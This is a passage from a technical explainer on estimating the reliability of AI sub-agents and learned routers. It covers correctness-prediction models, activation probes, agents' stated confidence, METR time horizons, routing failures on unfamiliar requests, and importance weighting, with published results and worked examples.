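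The last step is usually recalibration. Developers run the trained model on graded rows they held back, and fit a curve from its predicted probabilities to the observed share of correct outputs. Spline calibration joins several smooth pieces, so it can follow shapes that Platt scaling's single S-curve cannot. Like Platt scaling, it leaves the AUROC unchanged if the curve only rises.

### One predictor for many models

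*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the answers of ten open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The models answered in free text, and another language model with access to the answer key graded the answers.

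Each training example contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, the answer, and a grade of "yes" or "no". Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the grade, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the estimated chance that the answer was correct. They trained each "specific" predictor on about 10,000 graded answers from one model, and a "general" predictor on the pooled records of eight models, which held about eight times as many answers.

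These results are for two of the eight models on MMLU questions kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of answers that the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Answers by | Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained, stated confidence | 76.4% | 0.160 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Specific | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 |
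| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B, untrained, stated confidence | 79.7% | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Specific | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Gemma answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been right equally often. The specific predictor was barely more accurate than that, although its probabilities were far better calibrated and ranked the answers better than the untrained model's. On average across all eight models, the general predictor's accuracy was 2.2 points higher than the specific predictors', and its AUROC was 0.041 higher.

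The same pattern appeared on Spider, which tests writing database queries, a task closer to what sub-agents do. The general predictor's AUROC was 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B's queries, compared with 0.838 for the specific predictor, and 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B's, compared with 0.901.

The general predictor also worked on models whose records it had never seen. On Phi-3-mini its AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record, and on Qwen3-32B the two were level. A team that adopts a new sub-agent may therefore get useful predictions before grading any of its work, provided the questions are similar to those the predictor was trained on. The predictor probably carries over to new models partly because different models' errors overlap, which also makes their votes less informative.

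#### Do models know their own errors?

Developers often ask a language model to judge its own answers because they assume it has some private information about them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's correctness as well as their own. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%.

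To remove that advantage, they repeated the experiment with the questions alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. This comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because always predicting that Llama is right would be about as accurate. Two predictors that have learned little from the questions will score about the same even if one has private information. The results with the answers visible are better evidence that, for judging whether an answer is correct, a more knowledgeable model is more useful than a copy of the model that wrote it.

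#### What the predictor uses

Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what the predictions depended on. Given only the question and the answering model's name, the general predictor was right about 72% of the time. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised this to 78.9%, or to 76.3% if the model's name was removed. Adding the answer's full text to the question, name and letter raised accuracy further, because the way a model phrases an answer is related to whether the answer is right.

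Much of the predictor's skill therefore comes from using its knowledge of the subject to detect answers that look wrong. That helps with exam questions but would help less with a search tool that returns last month's inflation figure, which the predictor's own knowledge can't include. The predictor would then have to rely on the request, the form of the output and the component's record. Xiao and colleagues expect pooling records to help less in such cases.

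#### New questions

Moving to a new set of questions did more damage than moving to a new model. Xiao and colleagues took the general predictor trained on MMLU and applied it to answers to TriviaQA questions:

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| General, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| General, recalibrated with 5% of TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

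The general predictor still ranked the answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about ten points on average. Fitting a spline to 5% of the new dataset, around 700 graded answers, removed most of the error. This small sample was enough because the ranking was still good on the new dataset. If the AUROC had dropped to 0.58, as in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, recalibration would have helped little. One transfer between two sets of general-knowledge questions is a mild test, and a move from trivia to legal research might well make the ranking worse.

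When training isn't possible, developers can put graded examples in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five graded answers most similar to the new one and showed them to an untrained model. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in predicting Gemma's correctness from 80.7% to 83.3%, about the same as the trained 8B predictor's. But Qwen3-32B's ECE remained at 0.119, and each prediction took about 2.6 seconds instead of 0.125. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the examples.

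The better ranking lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. With the error rate held at 5%, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than a specific predictor.

### Reading a sub-agent's internal state

A language model represents text at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. If a sub-agent runs on an open model, its operator can read these activations after the model has processed a question and before it starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used these activations to predict whether six open models would answer correctly.

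They recorded the activations h at the last token (word or piece of a word) of each question, let the model answer, and graded the answer. They then averaged the activations separately for questions answered correctly (μ_true) and incorrectly (μ_false). The difference w = μ_true − μ_false points from failure toward success. The score of a new question is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

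score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, though real activations have thousands. If μ_true is (3, 1) and μ_false is (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.8, 4) scores 0.8, which is positive and so predicts success. The second activation doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second value. The score is not a probability, so an orchestrator would still need to calibrate it against grades.

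This kind of predictor is called a linear probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one for each model on TriviaQA, choosing the layer that worked best, usually one past the middle. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a "text-only" predictor, which used a separate model's numerical summary of the question and had no access to the answering model's activations. The AUROCs for two of the six models were:

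| Questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Text-only | Stated | Mistral 7B: probe | Text-only | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.558 |
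| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.617 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. When the questions changed, the probe was usually better, often by more than ten points, with exceptions such as Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on simple arithmetic. This is probably because the text-only predictor had learned which trivia topics a model is bad at, which helped little with cities or birth years, while the probe had found something closer to whether the model recognises what the question is about. Questions to which a model answered "I don't know" also had some of the lowest scores.

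This qualifies the finding that models have no special knowledge of their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues made their comparison on questions similar to the training set, where the probes used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also had little or no advantage. The probes had an advantage mainly when the questions differed from the training set. The two studies also measured different things, since Xiao and colleagues trained whole models to give a verdict, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read one direction in the activations.

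No method trained on TriviaQA predicted success on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Training on more trivia questions didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself worked reasonably well there, so the activations contain a signal for word problems, but it lies in a different direction. Success on a word problem also depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the question ends, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest probing along the chain of reasoning as well.

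A probe can be trained on few graded questions. About 160 gave good results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. A team could therefore train one probe for factual lookups and another for calculations. The main limitation is that vendors rarely expose the activations of their commercial models. A probe that reads only the question also can't detect problems that arise later, such as a website that blocks the sub-agent.

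Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on a model's activations at the first token of its answer. On TriviaQA, the classifiers predicted whether the answer was correct with an accuracy of about 75% or slightly more. For LLaMA 2 13B, the best classifier reached 77.9%, while asking the model for its confidence gave 59.9%, barely better than the 59.1% from always guessing the more common outcome. Asking worked much better with LLaMA 3 8B, at 78.9%, slightly above the classifiers.

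### An agent's stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect from a commercial sub-agent, because asking for it requires neither training nor access to activations. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tracks how good these confidence estimates are for 15 agents on two benchmarks. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing, and τ-bench simulates customer service. According to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers ran each task five times and asked the agents how confident they were that they had solved it.

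The tracker publishes calibration as one minus the ECE, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it. Converted back, its figures for two OpenAI models on τ-bench's airline tasks, from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, are:

| Model | Tasks solved | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
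| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.567 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.720 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The last column shows the score an orchestrator would get by ignoring the agent's statements and always predicting its average success rate. GPT-5.2's stated confidence scored worse than this baseline. GPT-5.5's scored slightly better, and it ranked results considerably better than GPT-5.2's did. If confidence followed bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, checking the least confident fifth of GPT-5.5's results would catch about 41% of its failures, compared with 24% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for checking at random.

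Results vary widely between agents. Across both benchmarks, the top-ranked agent had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.75. The agent that solved the most tasks (80.0%) had an AUROC of only 0.54. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80 for the leading agent on that test. In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but not yet Claude Opus 4.8.

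The Princeton researchers conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination, which AUROC measures, has moved in different directions on the two benchmarks and sometimes worsened. Calibration may have improved partly because success rates rose. An agent that claims 90% confidence in everything has an ECE of 0.40 when it solves half its tasks and 0.10 when it solves 80%, but in both cases its stated confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will solve.

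Bad grades can distort these measurements too. The researchers found that agents' confidence looked better almost everywhere once tasks with grading errors were removed. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and they blocked that access. A reliability model trained on grades from before the fix would have overrated the agents on work whose answers are not online.

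An orchestrator shouldn't treat the stated number as a probability, but developers can add it to the training table as another column and use the grades to learn how much weight to give it.

### Success and the length of a task

When an orchestrator delegates hours of work, the length of the job helps predict whether it will succeed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's data as a table of runs that lists the AI, the task, the human time and whether the run succeeded. The tasks are 228 pieces of automatically scored software work. METR usually had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded, but for 29% of the tasks it used a time supplied by an expert instead.

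METR's model is a logistic curve with human time t as its only feature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success. Each AI has its own α and β, and METR fits them by minimising cross-entropy. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of tasks that take 25 minutes. At these two points on its curve, the odds of success are 1 and 4, and the times differ by 2.45 doublings, so β is ln 4 / 2.45, or 0.57. The curve then predicts success on 95% of four-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

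These predictions are averages over tasks of the same length. If each task's chance of success followed the curve and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found 83% were. A predicted 50% therefore often means the AI almost always solves about half of such tasks and almost never solves the others, so retrying a failed task with the same sub-agent may not help much.

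Task length also hardly predicted how difficult the AIs found tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a curve that could flatten in that range, and tested it on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The curve predicted better than the line on all 12 of their measures, but the improvement was mostly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, well below those of current models. Using the same slope β for all AIs also predicted better than separate slopes on nearly every measure, another case where pooling short records improves predictions.

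METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. At a doubling every four months, an orchestrator using a year-old curve would underestimate a sub-agent's horizon by a factor of eight if the sub-agent's model had kept pace with the frontier.

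Estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks then in use were that long and many of their human completion times were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With GPT-5's slope, an error of that size would turn a predicted 50% chance of success into 34% or 66%. METR's fitting method also caused a smaller error. A penalty on β made the curves slightly too shallow until METR removed it in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

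The curve describes software tasks with checkable results, and it may not apply to other work. Nguyen and Fithian point to earlier studies in which the time a task takes people predicted AI success poorly, one on video understanding and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also see no reason why the roughly straight relation should continue for tasks longer than those tested. In METR's November update, models did worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. An orchestrator that delegates both programming and research planning should use the kind of work as a second feature alongside task length, with separate graded calls for each kind.

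## Why learned routers misjudge unfamiliar requests

A router reads a request and picks the component to handle it. For each component j it estimates a reliability, r̂_j(x), and a cost in dollars, ĉ_j(x). It then picks the component with the highest value of

r̂_j(x) − λ · ĉ_j(x),

where λ is the weight on cost. A correctness model can supply the reliability estimates. Suppose a large sub-agent is right 90% of the time and costs 1 cent per call, while a small one is right 80% of the time and costs a tenth of a cent. With λ at 10, a cent counts as much as 10 points of reliability, so the large sub-agent scores 0.80 and the small one 0.79. With λ at 20, the scores are 0.70 and 0.78, and the router switches to the small one.

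The router's choice depends on how accurate its estimates are. In the search-tool example, separate rates for simple and ambiguous requests stayed accurate when the mix changed, because calls of both kinds had been graded. But users may also send kinds of request that nobody has graded, and the router then has to extrapolate from the kinds it has records for. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in routers that choose between language models, but it also arises with sub-agents built on those models.

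### A nearest-neighbour router

One of the simplest routers looks up similar past requests:

1. A text encoder turns every past request into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a new request arrives, the router computes its embedding and finds the 100 past requests with the most similar ones.
3. For each component, the router averages the grades and the costs on those 100 requests.
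4. It puts the two averages into the formula and picks the component with the highest result.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested this router on two collections of recorded answers. RouterBench has 34,771 questions from seven benchmarks, answered by 11 language models, and SPROUT has 43,887 questions from six benchmarks, answered by 13. The models are old, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the strongest. Because both collections record a grade and a cost for every model on every question, the researchers could calculate how any choice of model would have scored. A router's score is its average grade minus λ times its average cost, averaged over 13 values of λ from 0 to 500.

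The router worked well on familiar questions. Its records contained 70% of each benchmark, and it was tested on the other 30%. It scored 0.7282 on RouterBench, compared with 0.6994 for always using the single model with the best record. On SPROUT, the scores were 0.8187 and 0.7868.

This success depended heavily on recognising which benchmark a question came from. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a question's neighbours came from its own benchmark, and on SPROUT 97.3% did, compared with about 30% for random picks. A simpler router that only looked up the best model for the question's benchmark scored 0.7212 on RouterBench and 0.8097 on SPROUT, achieving about three quarters of the gain over the single model.

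### Misleading neighbours

Torti and colleagues then removed each benchmark from the records in turn and tested the router on the removed benchmark. On average, a single other benchmark supplied 78.4% of a question's neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT.

The benchmark that supplied the most neighbours was usually a poor guide to how the models would compare on the missing one. For each missing benchmark and each value of λ, the researchers worked out which remaining benchmark best predicted the differences between models. The best predictor was also the benchmark that supplied the most neighbours in only 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a benchmark at random would have matched the best predictor in about 15 or 16 cases on either collection. For MT-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions, most neighbours came from the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU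 and HellaSwag, which were the two worst of the six at predicting how the models would compare.

Suppose a user asks for a calculation, nobody has graded any calculations, and the 100 nearest neighbours are multiple-choice questions about economics. The large sub-agent got 90 of them right and the small one 85. With λ at 10, their scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so the router picks the small sub-agent. If their true success rates on calculations are 85% and 40%, the scores should have been 0.75 and 0.39, and the router should have picked the large one. The small sub-agent's estimated rate of 85% is based on 100 grades and has a standard error of less than four points, but that precision applies only to the economics questions.

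On the missing benchmarks, the nearest-neighbour router scored slightly lower than always using the best single model, with 0.6615 against 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT. Its reliability estimates were further behind a baseline that predicts each model's overall average for every question, without reading the question. The router's mean squared error, which is the Brier score when grades are 1 or 0, was 0.206 on RouterBench and 0.207 on SPROUT, against 0.190 and 0.192 for the baseline.

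### Weighting several benchmarks

One remedy is to avoid relying on a single benchmark. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to say which of the known benchmarks a question resembles, and used its probabilities as weights. If p(f | x) is the probability that question x belongs to benchmark f, and r̄_fj is component j's average grade on that benchmark, the estimated reliability is

r̂_j(x) = Σ_f p(f | x) · r̄_fj.

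The estimate for cost works the same way. If the classifier rates a question as 60% like an exam and 40% like a programming task, the estimate is 60% of the exam average plus 40% of the programming average. These averages ignore differences between questions within a benchmark, but a single misleading benchmark distorts the estimate less. With the text encoder unchanged, the method scored 0.7006 on RouterBench, a gain of 0.039 over the nearest-neighbour router. On SPROUT it scored 0.7603, a gain of only 0.007.

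### Finding neighbours with a language model's activations

The other remedy changes how the router measures similarity. Instead of using a text encoder, Torti and colleagues ran each question through the first 21 of 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They used the activations at the last token, which routing papers often call hidden states, as the embedding. They did not change the router itself.

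The model that reads the question doesn't have to be one of the candidates, so the method also works for commercial models whose activations are private. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model's activations predict another model's success. On familiar questions, the activations of Qwen3.5-122B predicted GPT-5.4's correctness with an AUROC of 0.85. They predicted the correctness of the open model GPT-OSS 120B with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS 120B's own activations. This fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that a more knowledgeable model judges an answer better than a copy of the model that wrote it.

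The scores on missing benchmarks show what each change contributed:

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on the other benchmarks | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Neighbours by text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Neighbours by text embedding, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Neighbours by activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted benchmarks, text embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
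| Weighted benchmarks, activations | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

Part of the improvement comes from matching the answer format, which is either multiple-choice or free-form. With text embeddings, 76.4% of neighbours on RouterBench and 58.9% on SPROUT had the same format as the new question, compared with 99.9% and 90.2% with activations. Text encoders learn to group similar topics, so an arithmetic problem can end up next to exam questions about arithmetic that have a different format. Restricting the text-embedding neighbours to the right format recovered about 90% of the gain on RouterBench but only about a quarter on SPROUT. The source of the remaining gain is still unclear.

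Cost estimates sometimes contributed more to better scores than reliability estimates did. On RouterBench, replacing only the cost estimates with those from activations raised the score from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while replacing only the reliability estimates raised it to 0.6754. Cost estimates probably mattered more there because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a worked solution takes many more tokens, though the researchers did not measure answer length. On SPROUT, the reliability estimates mattered more, and replacing only those gave 0.7709.

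The average gains also come mostly from two large benchmarks. GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the neighbour router's gain on RouterBench, and OpenHermes, a set of general instructions, accounts for about nine tenths of its gain on SPROUT. Scores rose on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, but on MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, the score fell from 0.550 to 0.515.

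When cost was ignored (λ = 0), the routers also failed to beat the best single model on missing benchmarks. On SPROUT, that model answered 84.5% of questions correctly, compared with 80.4% for the nearest-neighbour router using text embeddings and 82.4% using activations. On RouterBench, several routers scored exactly the same as the best single model, presumably because they sent every question to it.

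A router with perfect hindsight would have scored 97.7% on SPROUT, but some of that apparent room for improvement may be luck, because hindsight credits the router whenever any model happens to answer correctly. If ten models each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one will solve it 97% of the time, yet no router could do better than 30% by choosing in advance. Torti and colleagues suggest recording several answers from each model to find out which differences between models persist.

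### Why other tests give different results

Losses were much smaller in some tests. Varshney and colleagues trained six routers on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tested the routers on 3,503 humanities and social science questions, and compared each with a version trained on all subjects plus two other benchmarks. In a second test, they removed Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, from the training data and tested the routers on 1,225 of its questions. The routers chose among nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers' own router, SharedTrunkNet, uses activations, and the others use text embeddings.

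| Router | Humanities: trained on science | Trained on everything | HLE: left out of training | HLE included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.2% | 88.9% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| One network per model | 86.5% | 86.9% | 12.8% | 39.0% |
| One network for all models | 87.2% | 88.5% | 30.9% | 42.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.9% | 86.0% | 19.0% | 41.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.4% | 85.8% | 23.4% | 29.8% |
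| GraphRouter | 85.6% | 91.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |

On the humanities questions, the nearest-neighbour router and the router with one network per model both lost about 0.4 percentage points, SharedTrunkNet lost 0.74, and GraphRouter, which links questions and models in a network, lost 5.7. The paper nevertheless describes SharedTrunkNet's loss as the smallest. On HLE, the losses ranged from 6 to 26 points.

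The humanities test is milder than removing a whole benchmark. All the questions come from one exam and share a format, so a neighbouring physics question may still be a decent guide to a history question. The choice of model also matters less in this pool. All nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions in the full dataset and all were wrong on another 12.8%, so the choice could affect whether the answer was right on only about a third.

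Some of the reported losses are probably overstated. The versions trained on everything used 85% of the full dataset, leaving about 2,170 questions for testing. The humanities test has 3,503 questions, so those versions must have seen at least 1,300 of them in training, with the answers graded. This would most help a router that memorises its training questions. GraphRouter had both the highest accuracy when trained on everything and the largest fall, which is what memorisation would produce. The HLE comparison probably has the same flaw.

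A router can lose little accuracy and still perform poorly. The nearest-neighbour router lost the least on HLE, but it started lower and ended nearly ten points below SharedTrunkNet. Neither test includes a single model's accuracy on the same questions, so they don't show whether routing was worthwhile.

*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tried to make routers more general by describing what each request needs. A separate model answers 16 questions about the request, such as whether it requires code and how many constraints it contains. A second model learns how these answers relate to the success of 20 small language models. On familiar questions from 15 datasets, this router was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the best single model.

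When the researchers removed one dataset at a time, the accuracy of the router using detailed descriptions fell to 67.0%, about level with the 67.3% of a router using ordinary text embeddings. When they removed a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, the descriptions gave 65.7% and the text embeddings 67.3%. The descriptions were then about as accurate as a router that saw only the domain's name, which reached 65.6%. That router had to send every question in the missing domain to one model, because the name was the same for all of them.

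Perifanis and colleagues explain that an accurate description of a request can still be of little use. If the records contain no mathematics, the 16 answers will correctly mark a new question as mathematical and demanding, but no record will show how each model performs on such questions. Uncertainty about the description doesn't reveal this gap. The researchers used familiar data to set a threshold for rejecting requests with uncertain descriptions. On domains missing from the records, it rejected about 3% of requests and raised accuracy only from 65.32% to 65.38%.

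Text embeddings did fairly well here but badly in the nearest-neighbour test, partly because the routers used them differently. A router that fits one relation across all its records doesn't depend on a single cluster of neighbours. In the experiments by Torti and colleagues, ridge regression, a simple linear method, used the same text embeddings and scored 0.6796 on RouterBench and 0.7674 on SPROUT. Both scores were higher than the best single model's, unlike the nearest-neighbour router's.

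### Choosing the single-model baseline

The natural baseline for a router is what a team would do without one, which is to send every request to the component with the best record so far. Some evaluations instead use the model that did best on the test questions, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be.

Suppose sub-agent A is right on 90% of requests in three categories and 60% in a fourth, while sub-agent B is right on 80% in all four. If the records and the test both contain an equal mix of the categories, A averages 82.5% and is the better choice whether the team chooses from the records or in hindsight from the test results. Now suppose the records cover only the first three categories and the test covers only the fourth. The team would choose A from the records, but A scores 60% on the test and B scores 80%. A router that is right 70% of the time on this test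 is ten points better than A, which the team would have used, and ten points worse than B, the baseline chosen in hindsight.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this difference on HELM Safety, a benchmark of how often language models respond harmfully. They used 393 requests in seven categories and removed whole categories from the training data. The figures are the share of requests that received a harmful response.

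| Number of models to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model chosen in hindsight | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Single model chosen on training data | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Router | 0.223 | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.082 |

In every column, the router does better than the fair baseline but worse than the hindsight baseline. In each test group, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful responses. The hindsight baseline always picks such a model, so even a perfect router could only tie with it.

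Choosing the single model in hindsight matters much less when the test resembles the training data. Under random splits of the same requests, it lowered that model's harm rate by only 0.003 with two models and 0.030 with 44. With whole categories removed, the reductions were 0.045 and 0.113. The pattern was similar on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. The reduction was at most 0.004 under random splits but nearly 0.03 when Bhatti and Vaddina removed whole groups of tasks.

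The size of the effect varies a good deal with which requests are included and how responses are checked. Much of the difference on HELM Safety comes from requests about copyright. Without them, the gap between the two kinds of split, for pairs of models, falls from 0.041 to 0.011. The figure of 0.113 for 44 models comes from counting a response as harmful if either of two language-model judges said it was. With one of those judges alone, the figure is 0.012.

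Beating the fair baseline didn't show that the router matched requests to models well, either. In most cases it sent every test request to one model, and its median advantage was zero. With two models to choose from, about 98% of its average gain came from picking a better single model.

On LLMRouterBench, a large collection of routing data, Bhatti and Vaddina found that choosing the best single model in hindsight gave no advantage with all 20 small models in the pool, even when they held out whole datasets. Perifanis and colleagues used the same pool. Their routers reached only 65.9% to 67.3% on held-out datasets, while the best single model, chosen in hindsight, reached 69.2%. Since hindsight gave no advantage with this pool, the routers' deficit of 1.9 to 3.3 points is probably real.

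Torti and colleagues made their baseline fair by using the training benchmarks to choose the single model for each value of λ. When every benchmark was in the records, the best single model scored 0.6994 on RouterBench and 0.7868 on SPROUT, but without the tested benchmark it scored 0.6618 and 0.7575. The nearest-neighbour router with activations scored 0.7007 and 0.7731, which clearly beats the lower figures but would only tie with the higher one on RouterBench and lose to it on SPROUT. With λ at 0, however, the best single model scored almost the same either way, so choosing it with hindsight can't explain why no router beat it on correctness alone.

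## Re-estimating reliability with few or no new graded answers

When requests change, a team usually still has its old graded calls and a log of new requests and outputs, and it may be able to get a few new grades. Several methods use these to estimate current reliability. Ungraded logs alone can't determine reliability, so each method adds an assumption about what changed and gives a wrong estimate when that assumption is false.

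### Weighting old graded calls

Importance weighting assumes input shift, in which only the mix of requests has changed. Each old call then counts in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of requests of kind x, the weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the estimate from n graded calls is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) · y_i,

where y_i is 1 if the output of call i was correct and 0 if not.

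Suppose the search tool's test set had 900 simple requests, with 855 correct answers, and 100 ambiguous ones, with 60 correct answers. Users now send the two kinds equally often, so each simple request gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each ambiguous one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimate is (0.556 × 855 + 5 × 60)/1,000 = 77.5%, which is the tool's true rate on the new mix.

This costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on only 100 calls. The effective sample size measures the loss:

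n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25) = 360.

By a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is about 360, meaning the 1,000 old grades are about as informative as 360 new ones. That figure is slightly too high here because correctness also varies more on ambiguous requests. The estimate's standard error is 2.5 points, about what 285 new grades would give. If the test set had contained only 10 ambiguous requests, each would have had a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would have been 40.

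Real requests are texts, and few repeat exactly, so developers usually train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and calculate the weights from its predicted odds. They often cap the weights so that a few calls can't dominate the estimate. This makes the estimate steadier but moves it back toward its value for the old mix. With 10 ambiguous requests in the test set and a cap of 5, the search tool's estimate would be 92%.

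Importance weighting can't estimate reliability on a kind of request that never occurred before. Suppose a fifth of the new requests ask for forecasts of next year's growth, and the rest are split evenly between simple and ambiguous. None of the old calls were forecasts, so the 77.5% applies only to the other four fifths. Overall reliability could be anywhere from 62%, if the tool gets every forecast wrong, to 82%, if it gets them all right. A trained classifier can hide this gap because it will give large weights to the old requests that look most like forecasts, whether or not the tool's reliability on them predicts its reliability on forecasts. The misleading neighbours in the routing experiments caused a similar problem.

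The weights also miss any change that the records don't capture. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, describe two ways this happens with text. The difference may lie outside the text, for example in who wrote it, or it may be in the text but missing from the numerical representation that the method uses. They bound the resulting error by

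ρ · (C_Y σ) · (C_D ν).

Here C_Y σ is the typical error in predicted reliability from ignoring the hidden feature, C_D ν is the typical error in the weights, and ρ measures how strongly the two errors are correlated.

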